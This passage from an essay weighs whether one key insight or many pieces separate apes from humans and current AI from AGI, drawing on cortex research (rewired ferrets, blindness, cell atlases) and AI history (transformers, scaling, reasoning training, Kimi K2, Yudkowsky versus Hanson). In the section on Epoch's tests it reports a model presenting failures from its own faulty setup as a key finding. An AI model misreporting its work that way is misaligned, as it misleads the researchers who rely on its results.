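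This makes the bottleneck more puzzling. If passing on knowledge is so valuable and apes can already do it a little, natural selection had plenty of time to improve it, by the same reasoning as the long-time argument. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* considers three explanations. It gives a 40 percent chance that advanced cultural skills weren't very useful until other abilities had improved, and a 45 percent chance that selection didn't favour them directly, partly because language needs both a speaker and a listener who can trust each other. It gives a 15 percent chance that they were too complicated for animals with weaker general abilities to acquire. Only in this last case would what humans gained have to be complicated.

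It is hard to tell from living people which explanation is right, because genes and culture have shaped each other for so long. For example, many Europeans have a genetic variant that lets them digest milk as adults. Ancient DNA and traces of milk fat on pottery show that people used milk for thousands of years before the variant became common. Someone who knew only that Europeans have the variant and a long history of dairy farming might guess that the variant made dairy farming possible.

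Modern children are very good at learning language, but this talent may have evolved after knowledge began to accumulate, among people who already depended on simple language. Similarly, cooking may have come before much of the brain's growth, or our ancestors may have needed larger brains before they could control fire.

### What each explanation would mean for AI

If brain size made the difference, *K*(human | ape) is small because most of it is an instruction to grow more of the same brain tissue. An AI developer who already had the equivalent of an ape's brain would then need more hardware but no further insight. Abilities could still improve suddenly once the system was large enough, so the human case would be a sudden improvement without a silver bullet.

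The genetic evidence fits many small changes between ape and human better than a single decisive one. But it only partly supports the many-pieces view, because most of the well-understood changes adjust quantities, such as how long cells keep dividing, and an engineer could often tune such settings automatically. Supporters of the silver bullet hypothesis can still hope that one of the thousands of untested changes created a new mental operation, but they can't yet say which.

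Culture makes a better case for the silver bullet hypothesis, at least for the claim that one insight could be the last missing piece. A modest improvement in learning from others could have set off everything that followed, if apes' brains already had everything else required. AI systems that train on human writing may not need an equivalent step, because they start with much of the knowledge that people have accumulated. But they could still need a better way of learning if the crucial human ability was not only to absorb what others know, but also to notice what is wrong or missing in it and add something new.

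## Does the cortex run one general algorithm?

Most of the well-understood genetic changes between apes and humans made the cortex grow more of the same kind of tissue. If that tissue learns the same way everywhere, an engineer who discovered the method could use it for vision, language and planning. Such a shared method would be the best possible biological support for the silver bullet hypothesis. If each region has its own design, the engineer would have to work out dozens or hundreds of designs, as the many-pieces view predicts.

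The idea that all parts of the cortex use a common method goes back to the American neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle. In the 1950s he pushed electrodes straight down through the cortex of cats and found that the cells along each track mostly responded to the same kind of touch on the same patch of skin. In 1978 he proposed that the whole cortex consists of narrow vertical columns with much the same internal wiring. Each has about 100 neurons, or more than twice as many in the primary visual cortex of primates. In his view, the circuits in every area perform the same basic operation, and one area deals with sight and another with touch because they receive different signals.

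Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld computer company Palm, brought this proposal to a wide audience in his 2004 book *On Intelligence*. The book influenced Andrew Ng, among others. Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, used the "one learning algorithm" hypothesis in his popular online course as a reason to study neural networks. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (Cannell, 2015) took the idea further. Cannell thinks that the only innate parts of the mind are the machinery for learning and reward, a rough initial layout, and a small library of simple circuits, and that everything else is learned. He contrasts this with the "evolved modularity" of Tooby and other evolutionary psychologists, who think that evolution built many separate programs into the brain.

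Steven Byrnes, whose forecast of a sudden breakthrough depends on a simple core of intelligence, claims that the cortex learns from scratch, starting out useless to the animal. He also claims that it learns in more or less the same way everywhere. The first claim could be true without the second. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised January 2026), Byrnes says that 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms in 50,000 parts of the cortex would still count as learning from scratch. But an engineer might then have to discover 50,000 algorithms, so the silver bullet hypothesis needs the second claim.

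The cortex has three layers in some places and six or more in others, and one well-known map divides the human cortex into 180 areas. Byrnes thinks these differences resemble different settings of a single algorithm, such as how fast it learns. He points out that three-layer cortex changes gradually into six-layer cortex, whereas no series of useful intermediate programs connects one that sorts lists to one that solves logic puzzles. This is a reasonable argument, but a gradual change in a circuit can still abruptly change what it does, as when slowly turning up the feedback in an amplifier eventually makes it howl instead of amplify.

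Byrnes's evidence for learning from scratch includes the cerebellum's 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many different combinations. The genome is far too small to specify each cell's connections, so he thinks they are random at a small scale, as similar connections in fruit flies seem to be. The cells that receive these random mixtures must therefore learn which ones are useful. He also cites research suggesting that the brainstem, not the cortex, controls most of what newborn babies do. But he says his confidence comes mainly from how many facts about the brain he has explained using these assumptions, and other people can't easily check that.

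### The rewired ferrets

The best-known experiments on the question involved surgery on ferrets, chosen because their brains are very immature at birth. The review *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes how researchers developed the surgery, first in hamsters. In newborn ferrets, Mriganka Sur's group at MIT damaged one of the places where nerve fibres from the eye normally end and cut the fibres that carry sound to the auditory thalamus, a relay station on the way to the auditory cortex. Fibres from the eye then grew into the auditory thalamus. The surgeons left its connections to the cortex intact, so the auditory cortex developed while receiving signals from the eye.

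In a normal visual cortex, each cell responds best to lines at a particular angle. Cells that prefer the same angle sit together, and around certain points the preferred angles change in order, like the blades of a pinwheel. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) looked for this pattern in four rewired ferrets and three normal ones in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*. The cells in the rewired auditory cortex were as selective about angles as those in a normal visual cortex, but they were arranged less regularly, with 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre instead of 4.5.

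The wiring inside the auditory cortex had changed too. When the researchers injected a tracer at one point to see which cells connected to that point, they found about 12 clusters of connected cells in both the rewired auditory cortex and the normal visual cortex, but only about four in a normal auditory cortex. The surgery hadn't touched these connections, so the signals from the eye must have influenced how they grew.

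Sur's group also tested whether the ferrets could use this pathway to see. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains that the researchers rewired only one half of the brain. They trained the animals to go left when the normal half received a flash of light and right when they heard a sound. Then they presented a light that only the rewired half could detect. The ferrets went left, although they should have gone right if they had experienced the light as a sound.

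The ferrets could also use the rewired pathway to tell coarse stripes from finer ones, but they couldn't make out stripes as fine as the normal pathway can resolve. The cortex may not account for all of this loss, because the eye cells that connected to the auditory relay seem to have been mostly of a type that carries little fine detail. Sur was cautious about what the results meant for blind people, saying that other areas could take over from a damaged visual cortex "in principle, but not in practice" (Bioprocess Online, 2000).

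Cannell's summary is bolder: "auditory cortex can become visual cortex, just by receiving visual data!" Makin and Krakauer (2023) make the strongest challenge to this reading in *Against cortical reorganisation*. They accept that the ferrets used the rewired cortex to respond to the light, since they stopped responding when researchers destroyed that cortex but not when researchers destroyed the normal visual relay. But they point out that an animal can detect a light without using a map of angles, so the test doesn't show that the auditory cortex had learned to do anything new. Telling coarse stripes from fine ones is harder, but it doesn't test angles either.

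Makin and Krakauer think the auditory and visual areas already had similar circuits and performed similar operations, so the auditory cortex could handle signals from the eye without becoming a different kind of tissue. This is a good objection to the idea that any part of the cortex can take on any job. But in making it, they accept much of what Mountcastle proposed, at least for the areas that first receive signals from the senses. They say it is an open question whether the experiment would have worked if the signals had gone to the prefrontal cortex, which lacks some of these shared features. Defenders of the silver bullet hypothesis need an answer to that question, because planning depends heavily on the prefrontal cortex.

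### Blindness and early brain damage

Blind people provide a natural version of the experiment. Some can read Braille at 7.5 characters per second, and others get around obstacles by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. Brain scans show activity in the visual cortex during both. Cannell takes this as evidence that the brain can learn to use its cortex for whatever task it faces.

Activity on a scan doesn't prove that the visual cortex contributes to reading, so researchers have tried disrupting it with magnetic pulses. In one study, blind people made twice as many errors reading Braille when they received pulses at the back of the head. Makin and Krakauer find this result suspicious because pulses there impaired reading more than pulses over the area that normally processes touch from the reading hand. The effects of such pulses can also spread to other parts of the brain.

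In 2000, Roy Hamilton and colleagues described a case that is harder to explain away. A woman who had been blind from birth and read Braille fluently had a stroke that damaged the visual cortex on both sides. Afterwards she could still feel the dots normally but could no longer read them. At least for her, the visual cortex had become necessary for reading by touch.

But the tissue may have been able to process touch all along. Makin and Krakauer note that in blind people the changes occur mostly in higher visual areas, some of which seem to respond to touch in sighted people too. If blindness only strengthens existing signals, no new wiring is needed. In a 2008 experiment, sighted adults wore blindfolds for five days while learning Braille, and by the end pulses over their visual cortex interfered with their reading. The effect was gone a day after they took the blindfolds off. New long-distance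 connections probably could not have grown and disappeared so quickly.

Makin and Krakauer apply the same reasoning to the kittens that grew up with one eye closed. Most cells in a kitten's visual cortex respond to both eyes from the start, so closing one eye mainly strengthens the other's influence. They argue that children who recover language after a stroke around the time of birth also rely on existing abilities. Language usually depends most on the left side of the brain, and when that side is damaged, language often develops in the matching areas on the right. But the right side takes part in language in healthy people too, and damage there can also delay a child's speech.

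These children are a good test of whether the cortex is fully general, because their brains have years to adapt. Most of them have lifelong problems with movement, thinking or behaviour. A boy known as Adam had brain damage from meningitis when he was one day old. At 16 he was still very bad at recognising faces, although he was much better with other things. If any piece of cortex could learn to recognise faces, one of the undamaged pieces should have done so in 16 years. The best reply is that the undamaged pieces may have lacked the right connections. An area that receives little detailed information from the centre of the visual field would be poor at recognising faces however well it could learn.

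### Specialists that share a learning rule

Hallquist cited the effects of brain damage to argue against Yudkowsky's picture of a simple brain. After damage to Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, people often struggle to speak but understand much of what they hear. After damage to Wernicke's area, further back, they may speak fluently but make little sense. Damage to parts of the temporal lobe can leave someone able to describe an object in detail but unable to recognise it. Since the same areas do the same jobs in nearly everyone, Hallquist thought it likely that each has its own wiring and that some of the wiring is complicated.

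He is right that an adult brain contains specialised regions, but a single learning rule can also produce them. In one of the simplest rules, which neuroscientists call Hebbian after the psychologist Donald Hebb, a connection becomes stronger when the cells on both sides of it are active together:

Δ*w* = *η* × *x* × *y*

Here Δ*w* is the change in the connection's strength, *x* is the activity of the sending cell, *y* is the activity of the receiving cell, and *η* is a small number that sets the speed of learning.

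Suppose a cell receives signals from nine light detectors in a three-by-three square. By chance, its connections to the middle column have a strength of 0.12 each, and the other six 0.10. Vertical lines fall on the square, lighting one column at a time. A line on the middle column excites the cell by 0.36 and a line on either side by 0.30, so each time a column lights up, its connections gain a fifth more strength if it is the middle one. If all nine connections also lose an equal amount, so that their total strength stays the same, the side connections fade. The cell ends up responding only to a vertical line in the middle.

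If the nine detectors respond to musical pitches instead, the same rule could make the cell respond to a note and its overtones, which tend to sound together. In 2011 Andrew Saxe, Ng and colleagues trained several simple learning methods on natural images, sounds and touch data. Each method produced features similar to those biologists have recorded in the corresponding parts of the cortex.

Cannell calls results like these "a computational proof of the one-learning-algorithm hypothesis". They prove that one method is enough to produce several kinds of specialised cell. But because several different methods worked, a biologist can't tell from the cells which method the brain uses, or whether it uses the same one everywhere.

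A shared learning rule can even explain why specialised regions are in the same places in different people. Damage to a small region on the underside of the left temporal lobe can make people unable to read, even though they can still speak and often write. This region is in nearly the same place in readers of English and Chinese. It can't have evolved for reading, because writing is far too recent. Its location probably depends on its connections, since it receives detailed signals from the eyes and is linked to language areas. Hallquist's evidence therefore shows where adults keep an ability, but it can't show that the tissue was specially designed for that ability before they learned it.

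To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to change what an animal experiences or compare brains before much learning has happened. In 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported on monkeys raised without seeing faces, because their carers wore welding masks. Monkeys normally develop several patches of cortex that respond strongly to faces. These monkeys didn't, but they did develop patches that responded to hands. This is what we would expect if the cortex used a general learning method.

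Research on people who have been blind since birth points the other way. In a 2020 study, blind participants touched 3D-printed faces, hands and chairs, and the faces produced the strongest response in the brain region that responds to faces in sighted people. The participants had never seen a face, so visual experience can't have created this preference. They had probably touched faces, however, and some inherited connection may carry signals about faces to that region from any sense. Both results fit a cortex in which genes determine much of the long-distance wiring and each region learns in a similar way.

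Those long-distance connections could be an important part of an engineer's design. Byrnes accepts that the layout may be fairly complicated, but he expects researchers to copy it from the neuroscience literature if they need it. Copying a wiring diagram takes less insight than inventing one, provided someone has already drawn it in enough detail.

### A few basic operations

In their 2014 article *The Atoms of Neural Computation*, the psychologist Gary Marcus, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone and the computer scientist Thomas Dean proposed something between one algorithm and a separate design for every region. They thought decades of searching for a single standard circuit had produced no agreement about what that circuit computes. They suggested that the cortex instead has a set of elementary operations, somewhat like the basic instructions of a computer chip, and that different regions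 combine them in different ways. Candidates include holding information in working memory, controlling where signals go, and putting events in order.

Their list has about ten entries, which matches Yudkowsky's 2011 guess at the number of missing insights. If each operation needs a separate discovery, their proposal favours the many-pieces view, though with fairly few pieces. But the lack of agreement is only weak evidence against a standard circuit. Researchers who can't yet explain what any single region computes would probably disagree just as much if every region worked the same way.

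In 2023 Nikolas Jorstad and colleagues compared gene activity in cells from eight areas of the human cortex. They found the same 24 broad classes of cell in each area, but the proportions varied, and the primary visual cortex also had some specialised cells of its own. Complete atlases of the mouse brain, published the same year, allow a comparison with older structures. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) explains that the regions of the cortex contain largely the same types of neuron as one another, with modest local variations, and so do the regions of the cerebellum. The greatest variety is in deeper structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, which have far fewer neurons.

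This surprised many neuroscientists, some of whom had expected the cortex to have as many as 1,000 types of cell. Chen and Macosko interpret it much as Byrnes does. They divide the brain into a "learning subsystem", which evolution enlarged by repeating the same units, and a "steering subsystem", to which it added many specialised cells for particular instincts and reflexes. They thank Byrnes for the idea of the two subsystems and for help with the writing, so their interpretation isn't independent support for his theory. The atlases are better evidence. Chen and Macosko helped lead the work on one, but other teams produced the rest and found the same pattern.

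Even so, a list of cell types doesn't show how the cells are connected, and an engineer can build a radio or a calculator from the same few kinds of component. In April 2025 an American project called MICrONS published a wiring map of about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with some 84,000 neurons and about 500 million connections. It shows that some inhibitory neurons connect very selectively to other cells, so the wiring isn't random. To find out whether the same plan repeats elsewhere in the cortex, researchers will need similarly good maps of areas that have little to do with vision, preferably in young animals.

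### The structures under the cortex

A general algorithm in the cortex would still be only part of a brain. Byrnes estimates that more than 90 percent of the human brain's volume learns from scratch, but this includes the cerebellum and striatum as well as the cortex, and he thinks each of the three learns in its own way. So even the most developed theory of a simple core includes at least three learning methods, and the question is how many of them an AI needs.

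The cerebellum looks like the easiest part to leave out. It contains most of the brain's neurons, yet Byrnes notes that some people live independently and hold down jobs without one. In 2014, doctors discovered that a Chinese woman had been born without a cerebellum. She hadn't spoken clearly until about six or walked until seven, but she had married and had a daughter. Her case suggests that the cerebellum makes learning faster and movement smoother, but that general intelligence doesn't require it. An engineer may still want something similar in a robot.

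The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that includes the striatum, are harder to dismiss. Cannell compares them to a computer's central processor. To count the red cars in a street, for example, the brain has to pass information from the areas that recognise colours and shapes to those that handle numbers, in the right order. Cannell thinks the basal ganglia learn to route this information. If he is right, an AI with only an artificial cortex would have the components of thought but no good way to combine them. But engineers may not have to copy the brain's solution, since a network could learn to control its own flow of information if its designers gave it suitable connections.

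The amygdala helps to attach fear and other emotions to what an animal has learned. A rare disease destroyed it in a woman known as S.M., who feels very little fear but has roughly normal intelligence. Byrnes cites her case, autistic people and highly capable sociopaths to argue that intelligence doesn't depend on the usual human emotions. These examples are good evidence that no single one of these emotions is essential to intelligence. They are weaker evidence that an AI could do without all of them, because each of these people lacks or differs in only some.

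The hypothalamus and brainstem are the hardest case for the silver bullet hypothesis because they contain so many specialised parts. Many of these parts are clearly irrelevant to a computer, such as the circuit that coordinates dozens of muscles with breathing during swallowing. But the same structures also supply the rewards that guide what the rest of the brain learns. In *Two subsystems*, a companion essay also revised in 2026, Byrnes compares a person with a squirrel. Their learning algorithms may be similar, but a person's brainstem might reward social success while a squirrel's rewards burying nuts in autumn.

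Byrnes thinks a few of these innate drives may be necessary for general intelligence. One is curiosity, at least early in training, before a system has learned for itself that new information is useful. Another is an inclination to pay attention to people and their language. Without it, he suggests, a curious machine might spend forever finding deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds. Human babies seem to have a brainstem mechanism that draws their attention to faces and speech. Byrnes says a competent researcher might build a good enough substitute after a couple of tries, or the task might turn out to be extremely hard.

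Marblestone has also come to think that much of the brain's complexity is in the goals that guide its learning. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, he says that since 2016 he has suspected that evolution built many specific cost functions, which are measures of error or failure that a learner tries to reduce. Different cost functions might train different parts of the cortex. On this view, even if the cortex ran a single algorithm, the brain would still need many pieces, because the algorithm would learn the wrong things without the right goals.

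How many goals an AI needs depends on the task. As Chen and Macosko point out, AlphaZero developed all its chess strategy from a reward of plus one for winning and minus one for losing. Nobody has an equally short definition of success for a scientist or a parent. Engineers can sometimes replace an instinct by choosing what a system learns from. For example, a program that trains only on human writing doesn't need a built-in interest in language, because it has nothing else to learn from. Curiosity is harder to replace this way, since a system that has to find its own problems needs some way to tell which are worth pursuing.

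## What building AI systems has shown

AI developers have made enormous progress without learning whether the cortex runs one algorithm, so the sources of that progress provide a separate test of the silver bullet hypothesis. One more idea could plausibly supply whatever is still missing if a few ideas account for most of the gains since 2012, but if the gains came from thousands of adjustments, the remaining ones probably will too. The computers may also have mattered more than the ideas.

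### What AI can do at the end of 2026

The best models now do extremely well on tests that researchers designed to be hard for them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small games whose rules players must work out for themselves, and it has helped solve long-standing mathematical problems.

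Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania's business school, defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" meets this definition. The definition excludes physical work and dealing with other people, and he finds that the model is still well behind humans in some important areas it does cover.

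Those areas are easier to see in ordinary work than in tests. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

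*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a typical mistake from an earlier round. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set the limit on their output too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A person who could design the experiment would probably have suspected the setup first.

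Paid freelance work shows a similar gap, though it is closing quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from a test in which human judges compare an AI's work with a professional's on projects such as architectural drawings and animations. Claude Fable 5, an older model than Fable 5.2, did at least as well as the professional on 15.8 percent of the projects. When the test was released, the best system did so on 2.5 percent.

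AI systems also do a growing share of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents finished 46 percent of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Part of the rise may come from researchers choosing better tasks to hand over. Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated success rates of 79 percent for watching training runs for problems, but 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

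Existing AI is far better than people in some fields but not yet dependable enough to do an employee's job in others. This unevenness is consistent with both sides of the dispute. The failures could share one cause, such as poor judgment about whether a result makes sense, which a single insight might remove. Or each kind of failure might need its own remedy.

### The transformer

The transformer, which eight researchers introduced in 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*, lets every word in a passage draw information directly from other words. For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares a word's query with the keys of the words it can see, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. In "The trophy didn't fit in the case because it was too big", the word "it" might put a weight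 of 0.7 on "trophy" and 0.1 on "case". If *Q*, *K* and *V* are tables of all the queries, keys and values, and *d* is the length of each key, the whole operation is:

softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*) *V*

Unlike an LSTM, a transformer can process all the words of a training passage at once, which suits graphics chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel.

The transformer was a real insight, since a few lines describe it and other people could build on it immediately. But it added the last missing piece to parts that already existed. Attention dated from 2014, the shortcuts that carry signals past each layer from 2015, and a way of keeping the numbers in a reasonable range from 2016. The boldest step was to remove the part that read words in order. Attention itself may not be essential. In 2023 Albert Gu and Tri Dao published Mamba, a design without attention that can also train on all the words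 of a passage at once. At up to about three billion weights, it matched or beat transformers of the same size. If several designs would have worked, researchers had more than one way to find the missing piece.

### Scaling

Scaling means training larger networks on more data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that a language model's error falls in a smooth, predictable curve as its size, data and computing grow. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula, in which *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens in the training text:

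error = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

The first term, 1.69, is the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula predicts an error of 1.99. Chinchilla took about as much computing to train, but it had a quarter of the weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and its predicted error is 1.94. The part of the error that a better model could remove therefore fell from 0.30 to 0.25, and Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every test the team tried.

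Most of what scaling achieved came from more computing power. OpenAI's GPT-3 had nearly the same design as GPT-2 but more than 100 times as many weights. Somebody still had to believe that a larger model would be worth the money, and that belief counts as an insight, but it could only take effect gradually. Each further reduction in error needs several times as much computing as the last, so the companies had to raise money, buy chips and learn to keep thousands of them working together.

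### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Developers can further train a model that has learned only from text by rewarding it for correct answers. In the version that the Chinese company DeepSeek described in January 2025, the model writes several solutions to a problem and a program checks the final answers. If 4 of 16 are right and each of those scores one point, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a right answer gets a rating of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and a wrong one gets about −0.6. Training then makes the steps in highly rated solutions more likely. The model learns to write longer solutions and check its own work without being told how to reason. This training raised the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a 2024 mathematics contest from 15.6 to 71 percent.

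Ronald Williams had already published a learning rule of this kind in 1992, but DeepSeek had a better model to apply it to. When its team applied the method to a smaller network with 32 billion weights, it reached only 47 percent, while the same network reached 72.6 percent by imitating solutions from the larger one. A short, known idea became powerful once the rest of the system was good enough, as the last-missing-piece reading predicts. DeepSeek put the cost of this stage at only about $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the final training run of the underlying model.

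How much the method added is less clear. Yang Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that models without this training could solve at least as many problems as models with it when given hundreds of attempts at each. They concluded that the training mostly made models produce good solutions more often. That conclusion was reasonable for the models they tested, but it is harder to apply to systems that have since helped solve problems no person had solved.

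### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, explains this history differently. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) he argued that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He mainly had search and learning in mind. Chess programmers spent years encoding expert knowledge, but in 1997 a machine that relied on massive search beat the world champion. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. The lesson is bitter because researchers enjoy building in their own knowledge, and doing so helps at first. But as computing keeps getting cheaper, methods that can use more of it eventually work better.

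Sutton accepts part of the many-pieces view. He called the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex", as Minsky might have, but drew the opposite conclusion about what to build. He argued that if there are too many pieces for people to design, they should design only the method that finds them. His explanation also differs from the silver bullet hypothesis, because the successful method may have been known for decades before computers were fast enough to show its value.

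The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied a week later in *A Better Lesson*, pointing out that successful networks still contain a good deal of human design. Image networks, for example, have a built-in assumption that a cat looks the same wherever it appears in the picture. The advice to use a general method is also incomplete, because someone still has to find a good one. Transformers and LSTMs are both general methods that learn more with more computing, but Gundlach and colleagues found that transformers need far less of it. Most of Sutton's examples are methods that succeeded, but EURISKO, which was also a general method, stopped improving.

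Data is another rival explanation for AI's progress. In the 2025 essay *There Are No New Ideas in AI… Only New Datasets*, the researcher Jack Morris names four breakthroughs and the new source of data each let researchers use: deep networks (labelled images), transformers (the text of the internet), training on human preferences (people's ratings), and reasoning (programs that check answers). He thinks each breakthrough mattered because of its new source. If he is right, the next big advance depends on finding another one, which might take an insight or only money.

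In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that large language models learn to imitate people rather than learning from the consequences of their own actions, and that they can't keep learning once they are in use. He expected systems that do learn in these ways to replace them. It would therefore be a mistake to cite him as thinking that large language models need only more computing power.

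### Dividing the credit

Several groups have tried to measure how much each cause contributed. Ho and colleagues, who estimated the transformer's share at about 20 percent, fitted a scaling formula to more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. They attributed 60 to 95 percent of the total improvement to more computing and the rest to better algorithms. These figures cover only the period before reasoning training.

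The range is wide partly because the causes multiply each other's effects. Suppose an old design scores 10 on a small computer and 20 on a large one, while a new design scores 12 and 40. Moving from the old design on the small computer to the new design on the large one gains 30 points. If the computer came first, it accounts for 10 points and the design for 20. If the design came first, it accounts for 2 points and the computer for 28. The design's share is therefore 67 percent or 7 percent, depending on the order. Ho and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each cause's contribution over every possible order. In this example, it would give the design 11 points, or 37 percent. The average is fair, but it hides that neither change would have raised the score much alone.

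Gundlach and colleagues credited most of the gain in efficiency to the transformer, whose advantage grew with scale. Sanderson and colleagues (2025) reached a related result in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* by testing examples of two kinds of improvement on a small model. Those that help at any size reduced the computing needed by up to a factor of 3.5, while those that help only with a lot of computing made little difference or even did harm.

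Once everyone has adopted the same basic design, progress can come instead from many smaller improvements. In 2024 the programmer Keller Jordan started a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible on eight graphics chips. The starting point, Karpathy's llm.c, took 45 minutes. By January 2025, 19 successive records had cut the time to just under three minutes, a 15-fold speedup. The largest single step, a bundle of four changes, made training 1.47 times as fast, which is 14 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. A new optimiser called Muon, which decides how far to change each weight, made training 1.26 times as fast.

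This is close to Hanson's description of many small improvements adding up to a large one. But a contest with a fixed design, a small model and a few weeks between records will naturally produce small improvements. Nobody entered a replacement for the transformer that needed a thousand times as much computing to show an advantage.

### The changes in one model

The report on Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, gives unusually clear measurements. The model has about a trillion weights, divided into "experts", or groups of weights that specialise during training. It uses only about 32 billion weights for any one token. Its design closely follows that of DeepSeek's V3, with these changes:

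| Change | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Muon in place of the usual optimiser | About 52 percent of the computing for the same performance, in the company's earlier tests |
| A cap on attention scores | No sudden jumps in error over 15.5 trillion tokens. Without the cap, scores in a smaller model had passed 1,000 |
| 384 experts, of which 8 are active, where V3 has 256 | 1.15 times less computing for the same error |
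| 64 attention units per layer, where V3 has 128 | Up to 1.2 percent more error, but the larger number would raise the cost of reading long texts by 83 percent |
| Ten rewritten versions of a text, each read once, in place of one version read ten times | A score of 28.9 percent on a test of factual knowledge, up from 23.8 |

If the savings from Muon and the extra experts multiply, the combined saving is a factor of about 2.2. None of these changes is a silver bullet, and the fourth deliberately gives up a little quality to save money. The first two also show that one improvement can create a problem that takes another idea to fix. Muon made training more efficient, but attention scores in large models trained with it tended to grow out of control, so Moonshot had to invent the cap before it could train a model of this size.

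The table leaves out much of what made K2 useful. The company also generated thousands of simulated tools and tasks to teach the model to act as an agent, but it didn't report how much each part of that work contributed. It also didn't retrain the full model with one change removed at a time, which would have cost far too much. Most of the measurements come from smaller models, and the effects of some changes grow or shrink as models get larger.

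### Who predicted better

In March 2023 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, what had made GPT-4 better than its predecessor. Altman said that OpenAI was good at "finding a lot of small wins and multiplying them together". He added that the company had done hundreds of complicated things, though outsiders might think it had done just one. His account strongly supports Hanson's view. OpenAI similarly attributes GPT-6 Astra to years of research in several areas at once.

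Yudkowsky's defenders usually reply that all those small wins improved a transformer, and that the transformer is simple. Hundreds of adjustments to a car's engine don't show that internal combustion was a small idea. The reply is sound, but Altman was describing the step from one model to the next, when the transformer was already six years old. The improvement over that step came from the adjustments and the extra computing.

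The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn compared the two men's record in a 2023 essay, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, and judged that Hanson had come out ahead on balance. Their debate covered several separate questions, and the answers since then don't all favour the same person:

| Question | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Would hand-entered knowledge work? | No. Yudkowsky was right to dismiss Cyc, and Hanson was too generous to it. |
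| Would a small team with secret insights overtake everyone? | Not so far. Several very large companies have stayed close to one another, as Hanson expected. |
| Would one system handle many kinds of task? | Yes, to a degree that fits Yudkowsky's view better than Hanson's. |
| Does ability come from content or from architecture? | Both. Models hold an immense amount of learned content, but a short program acquires it. |
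| Would AI that improves itself race ahead within weeks? | Nobody has seen this, although AI now speeds up AI research. |

In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a simple architecture can make a vast body of accumulated knowledge unnecessary. Hanson answered that Go is one narrow task, so the result is weak evidence about how many tools a general mind needs. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky said that events had turned out even further from Hanson's position than his own arguments had been, because systems such as GPT-3 were simpler and more general than he had expected.

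Yudkowsky is right about simplicity, but that is only the first of four claims that people conflate as the "silver bullet" hypothesis. The transformer can be described briefly, yet its large effect took years to arrive because each increase in scale needed more money and hardware. Hanson did better on suddenness, the claim that matters most for Yudkowsky's forecast. Neither man foresaw the approach that worked. In 2008, Yudkowsky was openly unimpressed by neural networks, and Hanson expected that scanned human brains running on computers would probably come before AI programmed by people.

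### Whether an insight is still missing

Many researchers think that something important is missing from today's systems. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76 percent of 475 respondents said that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Most respondents worked at universities, and they answered before the latest models existed. The question also doesn't separate people who expect one more breakthrough from people who expect two hundred, since both would have said "unlikely".

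Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs. The gaps he listed were learning from a few examples, learning continually, longer-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. He presumably thinks some of these gaps share a solution, since he listed more gaps than breakthroughs.

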